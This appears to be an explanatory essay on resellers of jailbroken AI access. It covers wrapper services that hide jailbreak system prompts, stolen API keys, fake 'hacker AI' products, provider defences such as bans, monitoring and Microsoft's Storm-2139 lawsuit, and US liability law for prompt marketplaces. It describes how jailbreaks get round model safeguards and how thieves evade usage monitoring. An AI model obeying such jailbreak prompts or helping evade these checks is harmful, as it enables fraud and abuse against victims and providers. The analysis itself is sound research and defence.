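Access resellers sell the use of a model instead of a prompt to copy. Customers usually pay a monthly subscription, and the seller has to find a model that will answer their requests and replace it if the provider cuts off access. Some sellers provide a working service, some lie about which model they run, and a few take the money and deliver nothing. Providers can make the business harder by banning accounts, monitoring use, retraining models and suing. But they have almost no power over a seller who runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download.

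### How the business works

The simplest way to sell jailbroken access is through a wrapper around a provider's model. The seller needs an API key, a secret code sent with each request so the provider knows which account to bill. The seller's website takes a customer's question, adds a system prompt that contains a jailbreak, and sends both to the provider. The customer sees only the seller's brand and the answer.

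Other sellers run an open-weight model on their own or rented computers, often a version that somebody has already retrained not to refuse. Dealers in stolen accounts and API keys may just sell access to the ordinary model, refusals included, for much less than the provider charges.

Someone who has found a working jailbreak can solve two problems by selling subscriptions to a wrapper instead of selling the prompt itself. Buyers can copy and repost a prompt, so its author may sell it only once, but a wrapper keeps the text hidden. A prompt may also stop working within days, as Hughes and colleagues found on cybercrime forums, and subscribers pay the seller to keep finding new ones.

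### The market in 2023

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings dated November 2022 to October 2023 on nine underground markets and forums, and found 14 AI services for sale to criminals. They also found 198 malicious bots on ordinary chatbot stores, 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT. Most of the study's headline total of 212 were therefore bots that anyone could open on a public site.

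The researchers asked each bot for malicious code, phishing emails and phishing web pages, tried every request three times, and counted the bot if at least one answer was usable, which is a fairly low bar. Of the 198 bots counted, 184 could write malicious code, but only 80 could write a phishing email and 31 a phishing page. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with 3,800 for 100 popular ordinary bots from the site's main page, although a few very popular bots could account for the difference.

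The 14 commercial services charged between $5 and $199, mostly for monthly subscriptions, and one charged 78 cents for 50 messages. WormGPT, the best known, received $28,325 in cryptocurrency between July 20 and September 12, 2023, in only 84 transactions, so it probably had few customers.

The revenue also doesn't prove that the product worked. Lin and colleagues paid for ten services but never received access to three of them: WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT. WormGPT's seller later announced that the service was closing because of media pressure.

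The chatbot stores were slow to act. The researchers reported their findings to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. In March 2024, 63 of the 73 bots on FlowGPT and 87 of the 125 on Poe were still available. Poe had asked for the bots' names, but FlowGPT hadn't replied. OpenAI acted much faster on GPTracker's list later that year.

### Sellers in 2026

Some sellers now advertise openly. Kriminal.ai, a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals, has an ordinary website that appears in Google's search results, with a free tier and four paid ones from $12.99 to $99 a month. Its sellers told customers that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". But Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that in August 2026 the security company ThreatDown found code listing Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as Kriminal's main engine.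 When the researchers asked the chatbot what it was, it also answered Grok, and it revealed a hidden prompt instructing it to ignore its safety rules.

A chatbot's answer about its own identity is weak evidence by itself, because a seller can instruct it to claim anything. But this answer matched the code and contradicted the seller's advertising. The code also listed Anthropic's Claude, but nothing else confirmed that Kriminal had access to it.

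Kriminal's site advertised more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, but the seller could have invented both figures. Even if they are accurate, they average about eight messages per user, which suggests that many people tried the service briefly and left.

Luciferus, which appeared on the criminal forum Exploit on August 24, 2026, takes the open-weight approach. Its seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The security company Sophos couldn't verify this and suspected, with low confidence, that Luciferus was built on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the forum advertisement listed plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the seller's own website listed them at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. When Sophos used the cheapest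 plan to request a program for controlling someone else's computer, the service supplied code. Sophos didn't run the code, so the test showed only that the service would answer the request.

*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking seller called Trim, who posted advice on jailbreaking Claude to a forum on March 31, 2026. By June 21 he was advertising an automated tool that looks for security flaws in websites. The tool combined Claude with another model and 14 conventional scanning programs. Trim said he had bought his Claude key from a reseller on Telegram for $4. His costs appear to have been very low, but much of this account comes from his own posts, so it is unclear how well the tool works.

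### Cheap access at somebody else's expense

Trim's $4 key came from a growing trade in stolen access. Google's researchers found sellers on criminal markets selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to a Financial Times report summarised in IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise to replace an account for free if the provider bans it.

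Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes the theft behind these offers. According to David's (2026) summary, thieves most often got in with cloud credentials that companies had exposed or lost, including keys left in public code. In several cases the victim had never used the AI service, and the thieves switched it on themselves. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and some lost $1 million in total before anyone cut off access.

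The thieves may leave sales to others. Google describes "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys, sell subscriptions and hide where requests come from. Google believes that stolen keys power one of them, Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. A service at that price would need nearly 1,700 subscribers to collect $100,000 in a month, so a victim can lose far more in a day than the seller earns from the stolen access.

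A campaign from December 2025 and January 2026 had a similar division of labour. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that Pillar Security set up decoy AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions. Pillar linked them to a supply chain that found exposed systems, checked that they worked and resold access. The sessions were attempts on decoys, not successful thefts, but they suggest that the search for targets is largely automated.

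Many customers may just want cheap AI. David has seen Reddit threads offering "unlimited premium AI" for around $20 a month, which would also appeal to students and programmers. Others plainly want it for crime. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that stolen keys power an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. It said the attackers were using either cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The agency added that the methods were familiar and that good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen.

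### Why buyers can't judge quality beforehand

In December 2026 the Russian security company Positive Technologies and researchers at ITMO University described what they found in the leaked source code of a "hacker AI" service. The service ran an ordinary open model from the French company Mistral, with a system prompt that told it to pretend to be an AI without restrictions, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). It was advertised as able to scan networks and generate viruses that change their own code, but it had neither ability. In practice it summarised public articles on cybersecurity.

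About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid. Similar services cost $60 to $700, so if each customer paid once at a price in that range, the service took in $12,000 to $140,000. Experts quoted in Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) said that customers of such services were overpaying for ordinary, safe models.

A customer can't easily find this out before paying. The prompt and the model are hidden, and the seller chooses the examples in the advertisement. The seller may also suspect that a customer who asks detailed questions is an undercover investigator. When Lin and colleagues asked the seller of DarkBERT what it could do, the seller became alarmed and refused to sell.

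Price doesn't help buyers judge a service either. Lin and colleagues gave nine services the same requests and recorded how often a request for malicious code produced a program that compiled, meaning the computer accepted it as valid code. The table covers the seven services with prices in dollars.

| Service, 2023 | Price | Code requests that produced a valid program |
|---|---|---|
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% |
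| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% |

Even valid code often didn't do what the customer wanted. The researchers asked for exploits for two known security flaws, and none of the 22 that compiled worked against the target software. Current models are far more capable, but a customer still has to find out whether the seller is using one.

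Refunds and reviews would expose many of the fakes on an ordinary marketplace, but a criminal who pays in cryptocurrency can't reverse the payment through a bank and is unlikely to sue. Reviews are also patchy. Lin and colleagues found no scam reports on the pages where sellers advertised, although users complained about WormGPT, FraudGPT and two other services in separate discussions.

Fakes can drive out working services when buyers can't tell them apart. Suppose a working service is worth $100 a month to a buyer, a fake is worth nothing, and half the services are fakes. A buyer should then pay no more than $50 a month. A seller who spends $60 a month per customer on a working service loses money and leaves, so the share of fakes rises and buyers will pay even less.

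The market hasn't collapsed completely, partly because stolen keys can reduce the cost of a working service to a few dollars. Sellers can also offer free tiers and trial copies, but a trial shows only that the service works at the time, and the model provider may ban the account behind it at any point. A seller's promise to replace banned accounts for free addresses that risk if the seller keeps it.

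### Terms, bans and identity checks

A provider's terms of service are its first defence. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes a customer agreement that forbids customers from renting, lending or sublicensing Microsoft's products without permission, and makes them responsible for what their users do. Such terms let a provider close a reseller's account without first proving that a particular answer hurt anyone.

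Terms of service are much less useful against thieves, who use honest customers' accounts. Providers also can't prohibit all resale, because legitimate businesses such as Poe depend on it. They have to rely on those businesses to police their own users, but for months Poe left up most of the bots that Lin and colleagues had reported.

Providers can ban accounts quickly, but bans do little damage when new accounts are cheap. Suppose a seller has 100 customers who each pay $12.99 a month, or $1,299 in total, and buys keys at Trim's price of $4 each. If the provider banned ten keys a day, the seller would spend about $1,200 a month replacing them, which is still less than the revenue. Bans would do more damage if keys cost $50, so providers gain a lot from making new accounts and stolen keys harder to get.

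Identity checks can do this for new accounts. In 2023 Microsoft acted against Storm-1152, a group that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Microsoft reports a large drop in fraudulent sign-ups but gives two versions of its size. One is that total sign-up traffic fell by about 60%, close to the share of sign-ups Microsoft had found to be abusive, which would mean that nearly all the fake ones stopped. The other, in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, is that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%, which would leave about two in five.

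But as with skill publishers, identity checks don't stop anyone from taking over an honest person's account, and stricter checks could make stolen accounts more valuable.

### Monitoring and retraining

Monitoring can catch a stolen account after the thief starts using it. According to Microsoft's complaint, its Azure OpenAI service, which runs OpenAI's models, checks prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each on a four-level scale. An optional check looks for jailbreak attempts. A separate system looks for patterns over time, such as how often an account triggers the filters and how serious the content is.

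A sudden jump in use is another warning sign. Google describes a thief who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. But John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times that companies new to AI may consider a surge normal. And when another group of attackers tested stolen keys with tiny requests, the victim's detection tools didn't flag them.

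Closer monitoring also conflicts with privacy. Microsoft lets some customers with confidential or legally regulated data apply to change its abuse monitoring, for example if they have no right to share that data. A thief who stole an account with modified monitoring might be harder to spot. Monitoring content can't identify a reseller whose customers ask only ordinary questions, so the provider has to notice that too many people are using one account.

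Providers can retrain the model instead of acting against accounts. They learn about new jailbreaks from their own records and from outsiders, some of whom they pay through bug bounties, and then train the model to refuse them. This protects against every seller who uses the same jailbreak, including those with stolen keys. But sellers can still switch to another jailbreak or model, and overly strict retraining can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

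Retiring an old model is more final. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI shut down two older models on January 4, 2024. But OpenAI was replacing outdated products, and a provider would lose a lot by withdrawing a model that millions of people still use. The sellers could also have moved to another model if the business had been worth continuing.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

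Microsoft has gone furthest in using the courts against access resellers. In late July 2024, it discovered that people were using Azure OpenAI customers' API keys to make forbidden images, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft investigated and concluded that they had collected the keys from public websites.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. The case stayed sealed until mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. The secrecy kept the group from moving the site before Microsoft seized it.

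Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software. Providers adapted it and supplied it to users, often with several levels of service and payment. Users then made images, many of them non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. According to the complaint, the harmful images number in the thousands.

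In February 2025 Microsoft filed an amended complaint that named four people as developers or suppliers of the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It also described an unnamed person in Austria who was linked to one of the websites. Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to sue again.

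Seven other defendants were unnamed users. Microsoft accused four of them of making abusive images of celebrities. The other three, who appeared to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, allegedly used the stolen access without making anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. The company therefore treated unauthorised use as a wrong in itself.

Microsoft sued under four federal laws, covering computer fraud, the circumvention of copyright protections, trademarks and racketeering. It also brought two claims under Virginia law, for interfering with its computers and with its contracts. It asked for damages and court orders to stop the group.

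None of the four named defendants appeared to live in the United States, so Microsoft had to explain why a court in Virginia could hear the case. It pointed out that companies in Virginia manage the ".org" and ".net" web addresses the group used, and that images passed through a computer there. A civil suit can be useful even if nobody can bring the defendants to court, because the court can still order American companies to redirect a web address.

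The seizure caused some panic. Members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and several people, including suspected members, emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. One sender claimed that a single reselling service had more than 3,500 users, which Microsoft did not confirm. Other people posted the lawyers' personal information and photographs online. Microsoft called the reaction evidence of a "powerful deterrent impact".

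It is less clear whether the lawsuit had a lasting effect. In its list of actions against cybercrime, which runs to June 2026, Microsoft says the seizure cut off the group's revenue but mentions no arrest, damages or final judgment. The list does include arrests in Nigeria over another service and prison sentences in Egypt over a third. Microsoft said in 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals on Storm-2139, so investigations may be continuing without public results.

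Even if the lawsuit ended this group, other sellers have taken its place. Hultquist said theft of AI access increased noticeably in 2026. The complaint alleges that three of the four named defendants had software that worked with other companies' models, so losing access to Microsoft's service wouldn't necessarily have put them out of business.

### Open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without an account or an API key. The company that made it can't see the prompts, and retraining the next version doesn't change copies that people already have. The company can sue someone for breaking its licence, but first it has to find out who is running the model. For this reason, Sophos considered Luciferus a more stable product than a jailbroken ChatGPT or Claude.

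In 2023 this stability meant accepting lower quality. Lin and colleagues tested two open models that sellers and bot builders were using, and both did worse at malicious code and phishing than the older OpenAI models. Open models still lag behind closed ones, but Positive Technologies and the ITMO researchers estimate that they now catch up on cybersecurity tasks in 5 to 13 months. If so, even a provider that kept every criminal off its newest model would delay their access to similar abilities by about a year at most.

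A year is still valuable if defenders use the better model in that time to find and fix security flaws. Criminals also need powerful computers to run a large open model for many customers. Some break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models there, according to the Financial Times report. Others can rent the machines, in which case the hosting company, rather than the model's maker, can cut them off.

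## When US law holds a platform responsible

Microsoft had a direct claim against the people who used its customers' stolen keys. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email written with a jailbreak prompt would find it much harder to sue the site that listed the prompt. A site that only stores other people's prompts would probably win that case, but a site that runs the prompt and returns the answer might lose its main defence. No US court appears to have ruled on a jailbreak prompt from a prompt marketplace, so the best guides are cases about other products, such as car software, casino games and ads for roommates.

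### One fraud and four platforms

Suppose a man uses a jailbreak prompt to write emails in a bank's name, and Ruth, a retired teacher, loses $20,000. She can't find him, so she sues the site where he got the prompt. Her chances depend on what the site does. Here are four fictional examples:

- Shelf stores prompts and lets visitors search them.
- Showcase has a "jailbreak" category, which it promotes on its homepage and recommends to visitors.
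- Till sells prompts and keeps 20% of each sale.
- Relay sends the prompt to a model and shows the user the answer.

Ruth has to get past a federal law that shields platforms. She also has to prove that the site did something wrong itself or is responsible for helping the man. Some plaintiffs get past that law and still lose.

### Shelf: storing other people's prompts

Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects platforms by forbidding courts to treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), courts have counted Google, Amazon, Craigslist, web hosts and libraries as interactive computer services. An information content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating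 or developing the information. A company can be both, so its protection depends on who developed the content that the lawsuit is about.

Section 230 shields Shelf from Ruth's claim because Shelf didn't write the prompt and her complaint is that Shelf published it. The shield applies even if Shelf ignored ten warnings about the prompt, because courts treat a decision to leave something up as part of publishing. The EU's shield, by contrast, has conditions. Shelf keeps its US protection if it moderates, since a separate provision of Section 230 protects sites that remove objectionable material in good faith.

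The law has exceptions, including those for federal crimes, intellectual property and sex trafficking. A federal prosecutor could therefore charge Shelf's owners if they had knowingly joined the fraud. Ruth can't use the federal crimes exception, because courts have generally limited it to prosecutions. State prosecutors can't use it either, because it covers only federal crimes.

The intellectual property exception can, oddly, give the seller of a prompt a legal route that the fraud victim lacks. If someone copied the seller's prompt and uploaded it to Shelf, the seller could bring a copyright claim that Section 230 wouldn't block, provided the prompt was original enough to qualify for copyright.

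Courts disagree about whether the exception applies to state laws. This matters for sites like Civitai because a person's right to control the commercial use of their likeness comes mostly from state law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, shields platforms from such claims. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, let a newscaster bring one in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021).

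### Showcase: promoting a jailbreak category

A platform loses the shield if it helped develop what makes the content illegal. The best-known case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a site that matched people looking for shared housing. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter listings. The Ninth Circuit held that this was a "material contribution" to the alleged discrimination. The shield still covered a comments box where users could write whatever they liked. Four years later, the same court decided that the housing laws didn't apply to choosing a roommate, so the site won the case.

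The closest case to a jailbreak marketplace is the Second Circuit's *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). EZ Lynk sold a device and an app that let drivers download software to reprogram their cars. Outsiders wrote the software, including many "delete tunes" that switched off pollution controls. A trial judge dismissed the government's lawsuit because EZ Lynk hadn't written the tunes.

The Second Circuit revived the case. According to the complaint, EZ Lynk had worked with two makers of delete tunes before launch and ran a Facebook group with one of them, and its support staff helped drivers who said they wanted to remove their emissions controls. The judges thought this could mean that EZ Lynk had recruited the makers and encouraged the illegal part of their work. They ruled only on the allegations, so the evidence may still clear the company.

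In the EZ Lynk ruling, the judges relied on the company's ties to particular makers of an illegal product, which most app stores don't have. Law professor Goldman objects in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that every app store works with developers to make their apps compatible. His worry is reasonable if later courts read the ruling broadly.

If Showcase only lets authors tag their own uploads "jailbreak", as FlowGPT did, it has a good argument that it contributed nothing. It would take a much bigger risk by inviting a well-known jailbreak author to join, testing his prompts and helping him improve them. Paying for forbidden material would be even riskier. The Second Circuit cited an earlier case in which a company lost the shield because it had paid researchers to obtain confidential phone records.

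Labels that a site adds itself can also count against it. Goldman describes a 2025 ruling against Viator, a travel site that had vetted a tour and given it a "Badge of Excellence". The trial court treated the badge as Viator's own contribution to the listing. Another court refused to shield Pornhub's owner at an early stage of the case, partly because the company had allegedly tagged and categorised videos itself. If Showcase's staff marked a prompt "verified jailbreak", Ruth could make a similar argument.

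Whether recommending a prompt is enough depends on where Ruth sues. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued TikTok because its algorithm had recommended a video of a "Blackout Challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, Nylah Anderson, who died after attempting it. The Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own "expressive activity", as quoted in Pospis Law's *3d Circuit Permits Lawsuit Against TikTok to Proceed*, so the shield didn't cover it.

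The court relied on a recent Supreme Court decision that the First Amendment protects platforms when they select and arrange other people's posts. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the selection is the platform's own speech, it can't also be information from somebody else. National Review reports that Judge Matey went further in a separate opinion. He would have protected TikTok from liability for hosting the videos, but not for distributing ones it knew to be dangerous. On that view, even Shelf could lose its protection after a warning.

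The EFF, a digital rights group, says the decision is wrong. A newspaper also chooses which letters to print, and common law could still hold it liable for what the letters said. Congress passed Section 230 to spare online platforms that liability, so the statute can protect a platform's choice of what to show even if that choice is the platform's own speech. This seems the stronger reading of the statute. Goldman (2024), in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, adds that holding the wrong party liable does not serve justice.

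The Second Circuit had already ruled the other way in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), and the Supreme Court avoided the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). Even in the Third Circuit, Showcase would be safer if the man had found the prompt through its search box. The *Anderson* judges noted that TikTok had recommended the video without the girl asking for it, and that they might have ruled differently if she had searched for it.

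Plaintiffs have had more success with claims about addictive design. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for features that had harmed a child's mental health, and in April the highest court in Massachusetts let a similar suit against Meta proceed, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026). These claims concern features such as endless scrolling, regardless of what the posts contain. They could matter to a role-play app that people use for hours a day, but they don't help Ruth, who was harmed by what a particular prompt could do.

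Ruth would also have to prove that Showcase's promotion caused her loss. In November 2026 New York's highest court ruled 4–3 against families who blamed Meta, Google and Reddit for radicalising the man who killed ten people in Buffalo in 2022. The majority held that the shooting wasn't a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed their platforms (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). Ruth's case is somewhat stronger, because fraud is a more predictable result of promoting a jailbreak prompt than murder is of running a video feed.

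### Till: taking a commission

Making money from content doesn't by itself remove a platform's legal protection. Goldman describes a trademark case in which a court protected Teleflora, an online flower platform, even though the plaintiff alleged that the company controlled, monitored and profited from florists' listings.

Section 230 may not protect a platform that processes payments. Apple, Google and Meta take 30% of what players spend on virtual chips in casino-style apps. In September 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Section 230 doesn't cover this payment processing, because PayPal or Stripe would have the same duty not to process illegal gambling payments, and neither is a publisher. The companies argued that they would have to monitor every app to avoid liability, but the judge said they could let developers use another payment company. By July 2026 the dispute was before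 the Ninth Circuit, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation that supports the players.

Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Shed Bulk of Claims Over Casino App Commissions* (2025) reports that the same judge still dismissed most of the claims against the companies because most states' laws on recovering gambling losses didn't apply to them. Ruth has a more basic problem because, while some laws ban taking payments for illegal gambling, no comparable law bans taking a commission on a jailbreak prompt.

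A legislature could try to write a law that holds prompt marketplaces responsible. New Orleans forbids Airbnb from collecting a fee for booking an unlicensed rental, and a federal judge upheld the rule in 2025 because Airbnb could comply without removing the listing. A judge in Nevada sided with Airbnb against a county that required it to verify, monitor and deactivate listings. If other courts follow these two decisions, a ban on commissions from jailbreak prompts would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a requirement to search for and delete them.

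Till's own promises are another source of risk. In December 2025 an Illinois appeals court let parents sue Care.com, which had advertised background checks on its nannies, because the claim concerned what the company itself had said. If a site promises to test every prompt, as PromptBase does, a buyer harmed by a malicious one could argue that he relied on that promise. Ruth couldn't make that argument, because she had never visited the site.

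### Relay: running the prompt

Relay's position depends on whether a model's answer is information from "another" provider. The prompt's author supplied the instructions, the fraudster typed the request, and a model produced the email. No appeals court appears to have decided who counts as the provider of such an answer.

Relay can argue that all the content came from others. Its argument is stronger if, like Poe, it uses another company's model, because then both the instructions and the model's words come from outside. OpenAI would find this harder to argue about the GPT Store, where it runs its own model. Reason, a libertarian magazine, treats the chatbot as the speaker, which would leave the company behind it without the shield.

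The argument against Relay is that the statute covers anyone responsible even "in part" for developing information. The fraudulent email didn't exist until Relay sent the request, and Relay may have added instructions or settings. Unlike Shelf, Relay can't say it merely left an existing text up, because it delivered a new one on request.

Companies seem to doubt that Section 230 covers chatbots. When a family sued Character.AI over a boy's death, the company raised several defences but not Section 230, according to Fortune (2025). Companies normally have good reason to raise that defence, because it can end a case early.

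Trial courts have drawn a rough line between using AI to moderate posts and using it to write or alter them. Crowell & Moring cite *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal court in California found that a site keeps the shield when it moderates with generative AI. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), the same court was willing to consider that Meta might lose the shield because of its AI tools for improving advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the *Bouck* judge accepted the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, and that the ruling doesn't bind other courts. Still, if improving someone's advertisement can make Meta a co-creator, writing a whole email should be stronger grounds for treating a platform as one.

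Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but it didn't become law. California has since passed narrower laws. Since January 1, 2026, its companion chatbot law, SB 243, has required operators to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets injured users sue. The duties fall on whoever makes the chatbot available, so a role-play store can't pass them to the hobbyist who wrote the character. Another law, AB 316, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

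According to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2026 that under the federal hacking law, a person rather than an AI agent does the "accessing". If an agent follows a malicious skill and breaks into a computer, a court would still have to decide whether that person is the skill's author, the agent's owner or the company running the agent.

Even a platform that should win may face a long case. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Meta couldn't immediately appeal a decision denying it Section 230 protection. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that companies now have to wait until the trial court has finished. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that large and small services will face long, costly lawsuits as a result. Meta can afford one, but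 a prompt site with a single developer might settle, or delete anything that could attract a complaint.

### What knowledge and what help are enough

Even without the shield, Ruth has to show that the site is responsible for someone else's fraud. Such responsibility is called secondary liability, and the Supreme Court has recently rejected three attempts to establish it.

| Case | What the defendants allegedly knew | What they kept doing | Why they won |
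|---|---|---|---|
| *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) | Islamic State supporters used their sites | Hosting and recommending posts, as for other users | They had not deliberately helped with the attack |
| *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) | Some dealers sold guns to traffickers | Supplying guns through the usual distributors | Failing to stop rogue dealers isn't the same as joining them |
| *Cox v. Sony* (2026) | Particular subscribers repeatedly pirated music | Providing internet access | They neither encouraged piracy nor designed the service for it |

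Cox, an internet provider, received at least 163,148 notices of copyright infringement over two years and cut off only 32 subscribers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded $1 billion to the music companies that sued, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the finding of liability behind the award.

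According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), contributory infringement now requires intent, which a plaintiff can prove only by showing that the defendant encouraged infringement or offered a service "tailored" to it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that the internet provider Cox should win but objected to closing off other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting. She thought internet providers would now have little reason to act on infringement notices.

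*Cox* is a copyright ruling, but Ruth would probably sue under state law for aiding fraud, and state courts can set their own standards. Many states require actual knowledge of the fraud and substantial help with it. General awareness that some jailbreak users are criminals would probably not satisfy *Taamneh* or those states' rules.

A site is more likely to be held liable when it knows about a particular crime and gives unusual help. Suppose the man tells Till's support staff that his bank emails aren't convincing enough, and an employee improves the prompt. Till then knows about the fraud and has helped with it. In *Taamneh*, the Court also left room for cases about unusually dangerous goods. It cited the case of a drug company convicted of conspiracy in the 1940s after selling a doctor far more morphine than his patients could need.

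A platform's whole catalogue can also affect whether it is held responsible. FlowGPT also carried games and résumé editors, so it clearly had other uses. JailbreakChat carried only jailbreaks, but people can also use these for safety research and explicit fiction. The easiest case for liability is a service like Kriminal.ai, whose sellers market it to cybercriminals.

Till could also be vicariously liable if the prompts it sells infringe copyright. This applies to a company that could have stopped the infringement and profited directly from it, even if it didn't know about it. Cox defeated this claim in the appeals court because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they downloaded. Till earns a commission each time someone buys a copied prompt, which looks much more like direct profit. Federal law offers a safe harbour to sites that remove infringing material after a notice and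 ban repeat offenders, so Till has good reason to do both.

### Whether a jailbreak prompt is a banned tool

Model providers might invoke section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which bans tools for getting around the digital locks on copyrighted works. It covers offering a technology, product or service to the public if it is designed mainly to bypass a lock, it has little other commercial use, or the seller markets it for that purpose. Many jailbreak prompts would meet at least one of these conditions, since their authors advertise what they bypass.

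A section 1201 claim would probably fail for the kind of prompt that Ruth's fraudster used, because the section covers measures that control access to copyrighted works. When a model refuses to write malware, the malware doesn't exist yet, and US law doesn't give copyright to text with no human author.

The claim is more plausible if the prompt extracts a company's hidden system prompt or long passages of a novel that the model has memorised. But the lock must also require some information or process, applied with the copyright owner's authority, before it gives access. A refusal that depends on how the prompt is worded may not qualify, and the novel's copyright owner may never have authorised the model provider to store or guard the book.

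Courts disagree on how far the section reaches. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the Federal Circuit refused to apply it to a universal garage-door remote because opening your own garage doesn't infringe anyone's copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit didn't require a link to copyright infringement. It found that the seller of a bot that played *World of Warcraft* had violated the section by evading the game's detection software. The protected work included scenes and sounds that the game produced live, which somewhat resemble a chatbot's output, although people at Blizzard had designed them.

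No court appears to have decided whether a jailbreak prompt is a circumvention tool. Microsoft made a circumvention claim against Storm-2139, but that group used stolen keys and special software, so even a win for Microsoft wouldn't show that a prompt alone is enough to support such a claim.

If a court accepted the argument, both hosting and linking could become risky. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the hacker magazine *2600* had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, and linked to other sites that carried it. The Second Circuit upheld an order barring both. The trial judge had limited liability for links to people who knew the material was there and was unlawful, and who linked in order to spread it. Under that test, a list of working jailbreaks would carry more legal risk than a news article with one link.

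### The free-speech defence

*Corley* also shows that the government may be able to regulate a prompt even if it is speech. The judges accepted that computer code is speech, but they held that the government could regulate what DeCSS did when someone ran it. A jailbreak prompt is written in ordinary English, which makes the free-speech argument stronger, but its buyers mostly want its effect on a machine. No court has decided whether the language or the effect matters more.

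*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) strongly protects people who merely advocate crime. The Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction and held that the state can punish advocacy only when the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. This rule would easily protect an essay on Showcase arguing that everyone should jailbreak chatbots.

Instructions get less protection when the publisher means to help criminals. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that the killer had followed closely. The Fourth Circuit let the case go to trial, and it later settled. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that it intended the book to help would-be murderers. Few prompt sites would do the same, so Ruth would need internal messages or advertisements to prove intent.

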